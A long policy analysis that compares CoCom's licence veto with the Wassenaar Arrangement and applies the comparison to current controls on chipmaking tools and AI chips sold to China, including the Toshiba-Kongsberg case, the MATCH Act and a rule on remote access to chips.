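Members refused 101 of the 5,322 requests, or about 2%. The United States made 42% of the requests and had none refused. OTA suggests that the American lead in computers was one reason it applied so often. Computers were among the most common embargoed items, and American companies were the preferred or only suppliers of many of them. In each of the four years, computers made up more than half the value of approved exceptions, excluding a few unusually large sales that never took place.

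The United States also used the veto most. In 1977 it objected to 30 of the 31 requests that failed. Its partners may have opposed some of the same sales, so it is unclear how many would have gone ahead without the American objection.

The 2% refusal rate probably understates the veto's effect, because governments had little reason to submit a request they expected to fail and could withdraw one that ran into trouble. In 1976 they withdrew 36 requests worth $187 million, more than the $162 million total for the 884 requests approved that year. The veto may not explain all of these withdrawals, since an exporter could also lose an order or fail to agree a price. The value of withdrawn requests fell to $9 million in 1977, so a few large deals probably account for most of the 1976 figure.

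Slow reviews could also hold up a sale without a formal refusal. The share of requests still pending rose from 8% in 1974 to 16% in 1977. American officials caused many of the delays, because several departments had to review each case and some officials did not know that CoCom had deadlines. GAO examined 76 requests that other members had made in 1977 and found that the United States reserved its opinion more often and for longer than its partners did.

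Despite the refusals and delays, the value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, before adjusting for inflation. In those years CoCom regulated this trade more than it blocked it, although one member was strict about approving exceptions.

### What the allies made of the American veto

European officials noticed that the United States was the member most willing to block sales and also requested the most exceptions. Some suspected that both practices benefited American companies. French officials told OTA that a member without a technology could object to a competitor's sale until it had developed the product itself. Others pointed out that rival governments, and possibly rival companies, learned about a potential order from every request.

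A West German plan to build a $600 million nuclear power plant at Kaliningrad shows how hard these suspicions were to settle. The United States and Britain objected in CoCom in January 1975 because the Soviet Union had not accepted international inspection of its nuclear sites. The West German government abandoned the project in March 1976, blaming a disagreement over electricity supplies to West Berlin. Many people thought the American objection was the real reason, and some suspected that Washington was protecting Westinghouse, an American reactor maker reportedly interested in the same business. West German officials and businessmen disagreed about whether CoCom had finally approved the sale.

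During visits to Europe and Asia, the National Academies' 1987 panel looked for evidence that the United States had used the exceptions process for unfair commercial advantage. The panel reports in *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* that it found none. This makes deliberate abuse less likely, though the panel could hardly have known the motive behind every objection. The allies' suspicion mattered even if it was wrong, because they had to decide whether to keep giving Washington this power over their trade.

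### A veto over lists and a veto over licences

Any CoCom member could block a change to the lists of goods that the group controlled, and could also block the licence for a particular sale. The Wassenaar Arrangement kept only the veto over the lists.

| Decision | CoCom | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Add an item to a list | Any member could block it | Any member can block it |
| Remove an item from a list | Any member could block it | Any member can block it |
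| Export a highly controlled item to a target country | Any member could block it | The seller's government decides alone |

Any CoCom member could block another member's sale of an embargoed item. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, the seller's government can license a sale even if other members object. Adding an item to the control list required every member's agreement in CoCom and still does in Wassenaar, so a single member can block a new common control. Russia has been the main obstacle to new list entries since 2022, yet the other members cannot block Russia's exports.

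The veto over CoCom's lists sometimes worked against the United States. Washington could veto another member's sale of a listed item, but only after every member had agreed to list it. In 1962 Washington wanted to stop its allies from selling large-diameter pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. It knew Britain would not agree in CoCom, so it took the proposal to NATO. NATO adopted the embargo, and the West German government made its companies cancel their contracts, but Britain ignored the decision. Italy also sold similar pipe to the Soviet Union, as did Japan, which was not a NATO member. OTA estimates that the embargo delayed the pipeline by only a year.

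The unanimity rule could also keep old controls in place. The 1987 National Academies panel wanted to let members remove items without unanimity. It warned that a single objection could leave the other members pretending to enforce a control they no longer believed in, and that lax enforcement might follow. One member can also block a removal under Wassenaar, but a member that thinks a listed item is harmless can openly license its sale, so it has less reason to pretend to enforce the control.

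The veto over licences gave CoCom's members a reason to want short lists, because every new entry could expose their future sales to an American objection. Canada, Britain, France, West Germany and Japan spent years pressing for large cuts. One estimate that OTA reproduces puts the embargo list at 285 items in January 1952, 118 in July 1958 and 149 in 1976. The end of the Korean War and better relations with Moscow also help explain the fall, so the veto was at most one cause.

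### The Toshiba and Kongsberg sales

CoCom's veto was stronger on paper than in practice. The committee was not based on a treaty and could not punish members. Each government decided for itself whether a proposed sale needed CoCom's approval, so the veto worked only if officials recognised a controlled item and reported it honestly.

In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company just over half owned by the electronics group Toshiba, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four milling machines for $17.4 million. The machines could shape ship propellers 30 feet across. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian manufacturer, supplied the computer controls. Smoother propellers would make Soviet submarines quieter. A spy ring in the US Navy had already warned Moscow that the Americans could track its submarines by their propeller noise, as Wrubel recounts.

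CoCom banned the sale to the Soviet bloc of milling machines that could move along more than two axes. The machines in this case could move along nine at once. Even an honest request for an exception would almost certainly have failed, because CoCom had stopped granting general exceptions for the Soviet Union after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979.

Toshiba Machine lied to Japan's trade ministry, describing the goods as a two-axis model for a civilian plant in Leningrad. Kongsberg told Norwegian officials that its controls were for this simpler machine, and both governments granted licences. Toshiba Machine later sold four five-axis machines, disguised as drilling machines, for another $10.7 million, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). The other CoCom members could not veto the sales because the paperwork described machines that did not need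 their approval.

Exposing the deception took a long time. According to the chronology in the CIA's *The Toshiba Case* (1990), by an analyst who worked on the case, American officials raised the matter with Japan in the first half of 1986. Tokyo denied the allegations then and again in December, when it relied on information from Toshiba. The United States presented its evidence at a CoCom meeting in January 1987. Norway then began a serious investigation, but Japan did not admit the violation until some time between May and July, after the American press had reported the story. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the Japanese trade ministry had also accepted the company's denials after an earlier tip from a source in Moscow.

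Norwegian investigators then found that the propeller machines were part of a longer series of sales. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*, their police report found that a Kongsberg subsidiary had supplied 140 computerised milling devices to the Soviet Union between 1974 and 1984. Most went first to companies in other European countries, which attached them to their own equipment and re-exported them. CoCom's delegates missed this trade, though in the mid-1970s they were considering more than a thousand exception requests a year.

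Estimates of the military damage vary too much to be of much use. King's College London cites a range from $1 billion to $100 billion and says the true cost is difficult to determine. The people who made such claims also had other interests. The CIA analyst recalled that many Defense Department officials used and leaked the intelligence to argue for sharp increases in submarine spending.

The Toshiba Machine case is a serious objection to the idea that the veto made CoCom effective, but it doesn't show that the veto was useless. Toshiba Machine lied to avoid a rule that would have stopped the sale. The German seller in the Emcore case had no comparable Wassenaar rule to evade. Under CoCom, a seller in that position had to hide something from its own government, which gave the government grounds to punish it.

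In 1987 Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with communist countries for a year, and Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company. A Japanese court later convicted Toshiba Machine (Los Angeles Times, *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*). National authorities rather than CoCom imposed these penalties, partly because of American pressure. According to a US government paper later released by the CIA (1987), Japan and Norway had recognised that their penalties were too weak and had strengthened their laws.

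A smaller French case is stronger evidence against the veto, because a government may have been responsible for evading it. In 1976 Cyril Bath, an American company, applied for a licence to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. Washington refused, then changed its mind after learning that comparable machines were available from France. It asked CoCom for an exception, but the members refused because France had never admitted supplying such machines. Wrubel recounts that investigators found the French had exported theirs without asking CoCom. OTA's figures show no refused American requests from 1974 to 1977, so CoCom may have refused this one after 1977.

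A government could also defy CoCom openly by declaring a "national interest exception". A State Department official told OTA that members had done so only about 12 times in 30 years. More often, governments kept difficult cases from the committee, either by deciding that they did not have to submit them or by dealing directly with other governments. Britain did the latter when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China.

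### What held CoCom together

Since CoCom could not punish its members, something other than the veto must explain why they usually complied. The veto rule stayed the same while the strictness of CoCom's controls followed political relations with Moscow and Beijing. CoCom shortened its embargo list after the Korean War and approved nearly every exception in the mid-1970s. It stopped granting exceptions for the Soviet Union after the invasion of Afghanistan, but in 1985 it let members sell China many more goods at their own discretion.

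The veto let one member's politics decide what the others could export. After the invasion of Afghanistan, the United States persuaded its partners to accept a ban on exceptions for the Soviet Union, but it could have achieved much the same result alone by vetoing every request. An ally that refused the ban would have gained few sales, so the allies were probably easier to persuade than if each country had made its own licensing decisions.

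American aid helps explain why the allies accepted this system. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe about $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's total trade with Eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion. The Battle Act of 1951 allowed Washington to stop aid to countries that sold restricted goods to the communist bloc. Washington never did so, and OTA could not tell whether the threat had worked or American leaders had avoided a quarrel. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. CoCom lasted almost another 40 years, so aid cannot explain most of its history.

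Secrecy also helped, but only by sparing governments political trouble at home for taking part. West German officials told OTA that a formal CoCom would probably collapse because some members, especially France, would not publicly acknowledge it. But secrecy also made violations harder to detect and discuss.

A shared fear of the Soviet Union better explains why CoCom lasted so long. The 1987 National Academies panel found that no ally seriously disputed that Soviet purchases of advanced Western dual-use technology were a military threat, though they often argued about which goods mattered. The 1991 National Academies report adds that CoCom had a narrow set of target countries and goods, and that consensus gave every member some influence. The military alliance strengthened these motives, particularly for countries that relied on American protection. But NATO survived the end of the Cold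 War and CoCom did not, so the alliance was not enough to sustain CoCom without the Soviet threat.

The allies also had fairly little trade to lose. Communist countries lacked goods that Western buyers wanted, which limited what they could afford to import. In the 1970s, trade with them was a small, stable share of Japan's total. A veto over sales to a much larger customer would have cost members more, and they might have accepted it less readily.

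For its 1979 study, OTA asked officials and businessmen in West Germany, France and Japan what would happen without CoCom. They generally expected only small changes. They thought their governments would still restrict sales of military technology, though some might still be exported, and that European governments would probably loosen controls on dual-use industrial goods. OTA called these interviews impressionistic, and officials had reason to present their national controls as adequate. Even so, the answers suggest CoCom made the most difference to dual-use trade, where the allies were least convinced of the danger and the American veto was most useful to Washington.

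### Why the allies would not keep the licence veto

Support for strict dual-use controls was weakening before the Soviet Union collapsed. According to *Finding Common Ground*, a 1991 National Academies report, most people its delegation met in Europe in the spring of 1990 agreed that the Soviet threat had diminished, though almost none wanted to abolish export controls. In June 1990, CoCom's members removed 30 entries from the industrial list and agreed to treat Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia more leniently in some areas. The report recommended that members go further and approve civilian sales of the remaining controlled goods to the Soviet Union whenever they could agree on adequate safeguards, making refusal the exception.

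After the Soviet Union broke up, even Washington had reasons to end CoCom's embargo. Lipson (1999) writes in *The Reincarnation of CoCom* that American officials thought it was holding back the conversion of Russian arms factories and the growth of market economies in Russia and China. Accounts differ on who first proposed closing CoCom. American diplomats traced the decision to talks between Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin in April 1993, but one journalist reported that Germany had demanded it at the time of the breakup.

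The United States still wanted a veto over export licences in the new body, but its allies refused because the threat had faded and they distrusted American sanctions policy. According to Lipson, they had also become more concerned about their companies' competitiveness and felt that the United States had dominated CoCom. CoCom had its headquarters in an annex of the American embassy in Paris, which did little to change that impression.

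Grimmett recounts that in November 1993 the members agreed to switch to national discretion from January 1994. They gave up the veto about three months before CoCom closed and long before the Wassenaar Arrangement existed. Russia cannot have been responsible for that decision, because it did not join the new group's negotiations until 1995.

Russia's membership made the veto much harder to restore. The Wassenaar Arrangement decides by consensus, and giving every member a veto over licences would have let Russia block Western sales. The members also had no agreed list of proscribed countries to which a veto could apply. They would have had to draw one up, which most did not want to do, or let every member object to sales of controlled goods anywhere outside the group.

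The consensus rule also lets any member block later reforms that would limit national discretion. At the December 1999 Plenary, the American delegation proposed extensive reporting before exports and a ban on selling items that another member had refused to sell. Grimmett writes that Russian and Ukrainian delegates reportedly blocked both proposals.

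## Which features matter for chipmaking tools

The United States never obtained a veto over licences or a no-undercut rule in the Wassenaar Arrangement. How much either would help it keep a chipmaking tool from China depends on who else makes the tool. If companies in several countries compete, a refusal in one country can become a sale in another, but nobody can undercut a refusal by the only country that supplies the tool.

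### Who makes which tools

Companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan make most of the world's advanced chipmaking tools. Lithography is the most concentrated part. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The best of these are immersion machines, which hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the pattern. Nikon of Japan also makes immersion machines, but ASML is by far the dominant supplier, according to the Reuters report *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*.

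| Tool | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | None | ASML | None |
| Immersion DUV lithography | None | ASML | Nikon |
| Etching | Lam Research, Applied Materials | None | Tokyo Electron |
| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research | ASM International | Tokyo Electron, Kokusai Electric |
| Inspection and measurement | KLA, Applied Materials | ASML | Lasertec, Hitachi High-Tech |
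| Coating wafers with light-sensitive film | None | None | Tokyo Electron, Screen |

*Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an article in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, rates Chinese etching and deposition tools at or near the level advanced chips require, though they may be slower and hard to mass-produce. It finds no comparable Chinese lithography machine.

The Dutch government does not have sole power over ASML's machines, because a government that controls an essential part can also stop the finished machine. Two German companies, Zeiss and Trumpf, are key suppliers to ASML, and some of its light sources come from Cymer, an American company that ASML owns.

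Refusing Chinese orders now costs suppliers far more than it did when GAO studied the trade. NTD's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Tougher Curbs on Chinese Chipmaking Tools* cites a US House committee report that China spent $38 billion on imported chipmaking tools in 2024, or 39% of the main suppliers' worldwide revenue. That is about 24 times the 2006 figure, before adjusting for inflation. ASML had sales of €32.7 billion in 2025, and Manufacturing Dive puts China's share at about 30%, or nearly €10 billion.

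### One seller or several

China has never received an EUV machine. The Wassenaar list already covered these machines, so ASML needed a Dutch licence to export one. The Dutch government granted a licence for a Chinese customer in 2018. American officials lobbied against the sale, and the government let the licence lapse in 2019 before ASML had shipped anything.

This denial of an EUV machine took place under Wassenaar's ordinary rules. The machine was on the common list, and the one government that could license it chose not to, even though the Arrangement named no target and gave Washington no veto. American diplomats had to persuade only that government. A no-undercut rule would have added nothing, because no other government had an EUV machine to license.

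Etching tools are a harder case. If Washington refuses to let Lam Research sell an etching machine to a Chinese memory-chip factory, the factory can ask Tokyo Electron for a similar one and will lose some time adjusting its process to the new model. The American refusal achieves more than that delay only if the Japanese government also blocks the sale, so a no-undercut rule could make a difference here. It would not bind the Chinese toolmakers that might take the order if Japan refused as well.

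Immersion lithography lies in between. A Dutch refusal would hurt a Chinese buyer badly, but Nikon could still supply some machines. Japan's controls on immersion machines therefore matter more than Nikon's small market share would suggest.

### The understanding of January 2023

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chipmaking tools to China and barred Americans from supporting advanced chip factories there. It acted without its allies, so ASML and Tokyo Electron could still make sales that their American competitors could not. In January 2023 the American, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an understanding that the Netherlands and Japan would adopt their own controls. The governments acknowledged the understanding but published no text, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether each has done what it agreed to do.

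Japan's new rules took effect on 23 July 2023. The Dutch rules took effect on 1 September, almost eleven months after the American ones. The table compares the three countries' controls.

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools listed | A wide range of advanced tools, plus other goods going to advanced Chinese factories | Advanced lithography and some deposition tools, with more measuring and inspection tools from 2025 | 23 types added in 2023, including cleaning, deposition, lithography and etching tools |
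| Country named | China, among others | None. Exporters need a licence for destinations outside the EU | None. Exports to 42 friendly countries and regions face lighter rules |
| Licences for China | Officials generally refuse tools for advanced factories under Chinese ownership | Officials decide case by case | Officials decide case by case |
| Servicing in advanced Chinese factories | Forbidden to American toolmakers | Allowed | Allowed |

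The Netherlands and Japan used their national discretion under Wassenaar to require licences for tools that the 42 members had not all agreed to list, and neither had to name China. Since November 2025, EU-wide entries for chipmaking tools have also applied to Dutch exporters, and the 2026 update added more entries.

The three countries' rules now differ most on servicing. American toolmakers are not allowed to maintain machines in China's most advanced factories, but ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron still do, even for models they can no longer sell there. Advanced tools need such constant calibration and replacement of worn parts that toolmakers station engineers at the factories full time. A country that refuses new sales but allows servicing therefore keeps the machines already sold useful.

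Between the companies' 2023 and 2024 financial years, China's reported share of sales rose from about 26% to 42% at the American company Lam Research, from about 26% to 36% at the Dutch company ASML, and from about 24% to 44% at the Japanese company Tokyo Electron. If American refusals had mainly moved orders to Dutch and Japanese companies, China's share of Lam's sales should have fallen. Chinese factories were buying heavily from all three countries, partly to expand production of older kinds of chips and partly to stock up before controls tightened.

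Totals like these can still hide orders moving from one supplier to another. Lam could have lost an order from an advanced factory to Tokyo Electron and still increased its Chinese sales by selling more machines to older factories. Tokyo Electron's share rose the most, which is consistent with some orders moving to Japan, but there are too many other explanations to treat it as proof.

More recently, business has begun to move to suppliers outside the understanding. Five large Japanese toolmakers reported a combined 12% fall in sales to China for the year to March 2026. *China's chip-equipment push starts to weigh on Japanese suppliers* (Wang, 2026) links the fall to the growth of China's own toolmakers. ASML expects China to provide only about 20% of its revenue in 2026, but this decline may be due more to earlier stockpiling than to Chinese competition, since China still has no good substitute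 for ASML's machines.

### American licences for foreign machines

The United States also influences its allies' exports through its own licensing rules. Under the foreign direct product rule, a machine built abroad can need an American licence if its maker used American technology, software or equipment to produce it. A related rule covers foreign machines that contain American parts. It normally applies only when those parts exceed a set share of the machine's value, but officials can lower the threshold to zero.

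In 2020 the United States used the foreign direct product rule to stop foreign factories from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei. It extended the rule to chipmaking tools in December 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). It exempted exports from 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, whose own controls it was willing to rely on. South Korea and Taiwan were not exempt.

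Two older ASML immersion models show how a country can use an exemption as leverage. The Dutch controls of September 2023 did not cover them. In October 2023 the United States extended its controls to any of these machines that contained American parts and were going to advanced chip factories, unless the exporting country had put the machines on its own control list. ASML then needed American permission for such sales. In September 2024 the Netherlands added the two models to its list, and the Dutch government took over licensing from the United States.

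The United States had gained leverage over Dutch exports without Dutch consent, which no Wassenaar rule allows, but it did not gain control over Dutch licensing. After the Dutch government agreed to add the machines to its control list, its officials kept their discretion over licences and could approve a sale that American officials would have refused.

Every CoCom member had a veto, but only the United States can use the foreign direct product rule, because it depends on American technology and American law. In July 2025 the United States dropped licence requirements for sales of chip-design software to China after Beijing agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American companies. The allies had no say in that decision, whereas any of them could have objected if the software had been under a CoCom embargo.

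The rule does avoid two of CoCom's weaknesses. Washington does not need its partners to agree on a list, and it can penalise a foreign company directly by fining it or cutting off its access to American technology. In the game of two sellers, this makes undercutting less attractive even to a government that sees no danger in the buyer.

But the threat failed in 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to resume work, and the administration withdrew its sanctions a few months later. ChinaTalk argues that the Dutch and Japanese position is different now, because Washington has been negotiating with both governments for years and the sales matter more to particular companies than to national security. A determined ally can still resist, because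 a company caught between two conflicting legal orders has to disobey one of them, and its home government can punish it more easily.

### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress want the law to require the use of this leverage. On 2 April 2026 they introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in the House of Representatives. Its main purpose, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Lawmakers Propose Crackdown on Chip Tool Sales to China* (2026), was to put companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron under the tougher curbs that American toolmakers face. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April.

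The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) would give American officials 60 days from enactment to list the tools and Chinese factories it covered. Meanwhile, they would ask allied supplier countries to adopt matching controls. After 150 days, they would have to certify to Congress that every one of these countries had done so, or name those that had not. The United States would then claim jurisdiction over the covered tools from the named countries and block the sales itself. It could lift these controls once a country matched the American ones, but would have to reimpose them if the country later relaxed its policy.

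The bill's test for choosing tools is very different from Wassenaar's. Officials would look for equipment that no "country of concern" makes in large numbers and at a quality comparable to the market leader's. They would not have to show that a tool had a particular military use. The bill also covers all immersion DUV machines, whatever their performance, along with several kinds of etching and deposition tools. It names five countries of concern: China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Russia could block any such test or list of countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

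The controls would apply to all of China, except existing factories that foreign companies own and operate. Even an honest Chinese company making ordinary chips for washing machines could no longer buy an immersion machine, because the same machine could help another company make advanced chips.

Congress has revised the terms several times. Reuters reported that the sponsors scaled the bill back after allies and American technology companies objected, but kept the countrywide restriction on immersion machines. In June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Baumgartner, 2026) proposed a milder version as an addition to the annual defence bill. Congressional leaders had agreed on terms by early December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes those terms, based on Bloomberg's reporting.

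| | House bill, April | Proposed amendment, June | Terms reported in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 60 days | Not reported |
| Licences to sell covered tools | Refused | Refused in most cases | Restricted, with details unpublished |
| Servicing at covered factories | Refused | Allowed with a licence | Allowed with US permission |

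On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to the defence bill. This was the last approval the sponsors needed from congressional leaders. As of 4 December neither chamber had passed the final package, and its text was still unpublished. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the MATCH Act has a good chance of becoming law if it stays in the package.

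Under the June amendment, Congress would also have American officials judge how allies use their licensing discretion, which Wassenaar's members have never allowed one another to do. Those officials would have to reimpose controls if an ally "materially weakened" its own, "including through licensing administration policies or practices". The Netherlands could not avoid this by adding a machine to its control list and then approving most sales.

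### The allies' objections and the American reply

Most of the allied criticism concerns who decides on export controls, not whether China should have the tools. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that a Dutch foreign ministry spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", and the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress asking it to reconsider. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch opposition at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Xinhua is a Chinese state agency with an interest in publicising a quarrel among the allies, but it was relaying a POLITICO report and quoting ministers by name.

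The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, told reporters that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He added that European controls were effective and there was no leakage. If he meant that companies were not evading European law, this does not address the American complaint, which is about sales and servicing that European law permits.

The companies raising commercial objections have a great deal to lose. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that restrictions would only make Chinese companies develop their own tools faster. The recent losses of Japanese toolmakers give this some support. But China adopted its policy of building a self-sufficient chip industry in 2014, long before the current controls, so forgoing new restrictions would not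 end that effort. Dassen's argument is stronger when applied to funding, because a Chinese toolmaker with guaranteed customers can spend more on research.

American supporters answer that the allies have had years to match the controls voluntarily. They also argue that it is unfair for American toolmakers to have given up servicing work in China's advanced factories while their foreign competitors continue to earn money from it. The fairness argument is strongest for etching and deposition, where Lam Research and Applied Materials compete directly with Tokyo Electron. It is weaker for lithography, because no American company makes a machine that competes with ASML's.

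Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that China cannot make its own chips without these tools and probably won't be able to for years. That is plausible for the most advanced lithography, but Mast overlooks the machines Chinese factories already own and the progress of Chinese etching and deposition tools.

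### What each rule would have changed

Naming a target would have made little difference to the sale of EUV machines, which the Netherlands stopped without one. It would have mattered more for older tools, if the suppliers had named the whole country. American controls have often applied to particular Chinese companies, and the Congressional Research Service found in 2025 that this left gaps. The memory-chip maker CXMT was not on the main American blacklist and could still buy American tools. American officials also accused some unlisted companies of passing controlled tools to SMIC. An agreement to treat China as a single destination would have closed these routes for the tools it covered, but it would also have stopped many harmless sales.

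Prior approval would have made the most difference. With a CoCom-style veto, the United States could have blocked ASML's immersion sales from October 2022, instead of waiting almost a year for Dutch controls and nearly two years for the Dutch to list the two older models. Chinese buyers used such delays to stockpile. The MATCH Act would recreate part of the veto, but its deadline would also give Chinese buyers 150 days' warning. The House bill's rules for extending the deadline refer to the risk of stockpiling.

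Allies would be no more willing to accept such a veto by treaty than they were in 1993. They would also want a veto over American sales, which Congress has not offered.

A duty to consult before undercutting would have changed very little, because the governments were already negotiating over these tools before and after January 2023. The Dutch knew what Washington wanted and disagreed with part of it. By June 2026, Dutch ministers were in Washington for the second time in a short period to discuss the MATCH Act, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026).

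The Australia Group's wording would not have applied to the most disputed business, because no government had refused an essentially identical export. No American company made immersion machines, so American officials had no such export to refuse, and a Dutch sale undercut nobody. Tokyo Electron also undercuts nobody when it repairs its own etching machine in a factory where Lam Research may not repair a Lam machine. The rule could have helped with new etching and deposition tools, because a buyer refused by the United States might turn to Japan. But American companies that expect a refusal may never apply for a licence, and then there would be no refusal for the rule to cover.

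Prompt notices would have helped only slightly. The United States publishes its controls and its blacklist, so Dutch and Japanese officials did not need a notice to learn that it opposed supplying SMIC. But a notice could have identified a little-known company that was buying for SMIC and, if sent within days, might have stopped a shipment. Wassenaar's half-yearly totals could not do that.

A shared rule on servicing could have had a large effect without blocking any new sales. Some experts think advanced tools in Chinese factories would all stop working within a year without foreign support, but ChinaTalk gives good reasons to doubt this. Many of the engineers who service the machines are Chinese and could take jobs with the factories or local contractors. Chinese suppliers could replace some parts, including the lasers used as light sources, and unauthorised vendors already sell others.

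Parts are probably a tighter limit than labour. A factory can hire an ASML engineer in Shanghai, but it cannot get precision optics that way. A rule that stopped engineers' visits but let parts through would therefore achieve little, and a rule on parts would need several countries to cooperate. For example, replacement lasers for a Dutch lithography machine may come from Cymer in the United States or Gigaphoton in Japan. If only one of those governments refused to license them, the factory could keep its machines running with lasers from the other country, and a no-undercut rule would start to matter for lithography.

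The terms reported in December would leave decisions about servicing to American licensing officials, who could refuse every request from an advanced Chinese factory or approve enough to keep its machines working. The allies would lose their discretion over servicing, and the result would depend on the American administration. The administration that took office in January 2025 has not substantively tightened its controls on chipmaking tools.

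## Which features matter for AI chips

Competing sellers in allied countries are a smaller problem for controls on AI chips than for controls on chipmaking tools. A Chinese factory that cannot buy an American etching machine may be able to get a similar one from Japan, but a Chinese company that wants the best AI chips has no such alternative, because two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, design most of them. The US government has more trouble with companies in third countries that resell chips or rent them out to Chinese users, and its own policy on selling chips to China has changed repeatedly.

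### Who makes the chips

Nvidia designs the H200, a powerful processor for training and running AI models, and TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, makes it in Taiwan, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Taiwan does not participate in the Wassenaar Arrangement, so it has made no commitment to the members to control these chips and receives none of their notices about refused licences.

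American law covers most of that gap. Nearly every advanced chip depends on American technology somewhere in its design or manufacture, so under the foreign direct product rule a chip made in Taiwan can need an American licence before it goes to China. The US government can stop such a sale without relying on Wassenaar, much as the Dutch government could stop the sale of an EUV machine.

Memory is an exception. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of chips stacked in layers to supply data quickly. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix compete with the American company Micron to supply it, so if one government blocked exports, a company in another country could make the sale. The Congressional Research Service recounts that in 2024 the United States restricted this memory for the whole of China and extended the controls to South Korean firms operating there.

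### Resale and rented computing

AI chips are easier to divert than chipmaking tools. A lithography machine fills a room and needs regular visits from its maker's engineers, but a few hundred processors fit in a van and can run for years without Nvidia's help. A company in Southeast Asia can order servers for its own data centre and sell them on to a buyer in China.

The number of chips that have reached China this way is unknown. Senators asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about it on 3 December 2026, and *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) lists it among the questions still unanswered. Members of Congress are also asking whether American officials mishandled an investigation into suspected diversion through Singapore, according to *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026).

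A Chinese company can also use the chips without acquiring any. For example, it can open an account with a data centre in Malaysia, upload its code and data, run the processors there for several weeks and download the finished model. In 2009 BIS concluded that American export rules did not cover supplying computing power in this way, and it repeated this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how the Chinese AI company iFlyTek got access to Nvidia's restricted A100 chips by renting them through third parties.

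### The American rule of November 2026

An American rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), deals with both resale and renting. As an interim final rule, it took effect immediately, on 19 November, while the agency collects comments.

To limit resale, the rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one.

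The controls on renting apply worldwide. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre that will supply large amounts of computing to a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The same rule applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. Officials decide each application on its merits.

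The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, an American measure of computing speed, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chips of the H200's class score below 21,000 each, so a data centre could supply computing power from more than 570 of them without a licence. Data centres that operate as a single network count as one. A Chinese customer could apparently stay below the limit by renting from several unconnected operators, but would then struggle to train one large model across all of them.

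The rule also covers data centres that take on Chinese customers after their chips arrive. Operators that were already supplying large amounts of computing to such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or risk losing access to future exports. BIS has threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter licensing on countries that tolerate evasion.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows its users, because it does not regard them as the same kind of threat. The processors that run these systems can also train language models, so the exemption depends on operators knowing what their customers are doing.

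Lawyers may challenge the rule. Morrison Foerster calls some of its statements about earlier data centre deployments "contestable". BIS still regulates the chips, including changes in how their owners use them, rather than the rented service. A bill that the House of Representatives passed in January 2026 would let BIS regulate remote access directly, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains.

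### What a control list could cover

AI chips are objects that cross borders, so a list-based regime could cover them. Members would only need to agree on a list entry, as EU governments have for some advanced computing chips.

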